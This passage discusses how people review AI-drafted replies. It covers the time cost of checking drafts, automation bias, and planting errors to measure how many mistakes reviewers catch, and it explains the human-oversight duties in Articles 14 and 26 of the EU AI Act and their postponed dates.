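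Suppose a doctor reviews 30 drafted replies a day and, for each one, spends a minute writing down a first judgement and another minute checking the draft against the list of required content. That adds an hour to the day. If each draft saves less than two minutes, the doctor would be faster writing the replies from scratch. An organisation that gives reviewers no time for these checks overestimates how much time drafting saves. Extra time doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, some forms of help made people much slower without making them more accurate.

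Tate and Yang (2026), in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, warn of a cycle in which overloaded experts resign and employers replace them with junior staff, who trust AI drafts more and approve them faster. Junior staff may also lack the knowledge to notice a wrong but plausible detail. Planting errors in the drafts could reveal a decline in review quality before it caused harm, if managers checked how many of those errors reviewers caught.

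Reviewers also need the authority to send a draft back. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and has already found six in one document has probably missed about four more. When a draft has enough errors, discarding it is safer than continuing to correct it. Reviewers will rarely discard drafts if their employer judges them by how many they approve.

### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical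 features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum hit rate or requires planted errors. A company could give its reviewers a course on automation bias and a button to reject the output without measuring how many errors they miss. Research on warnings suggests such a course would do little by itself.

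These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing people for credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A language model that drafts news articles or conference papers usually falls outside both groups, so publishers and conferences will still decide for themselves how carefully to review its work.
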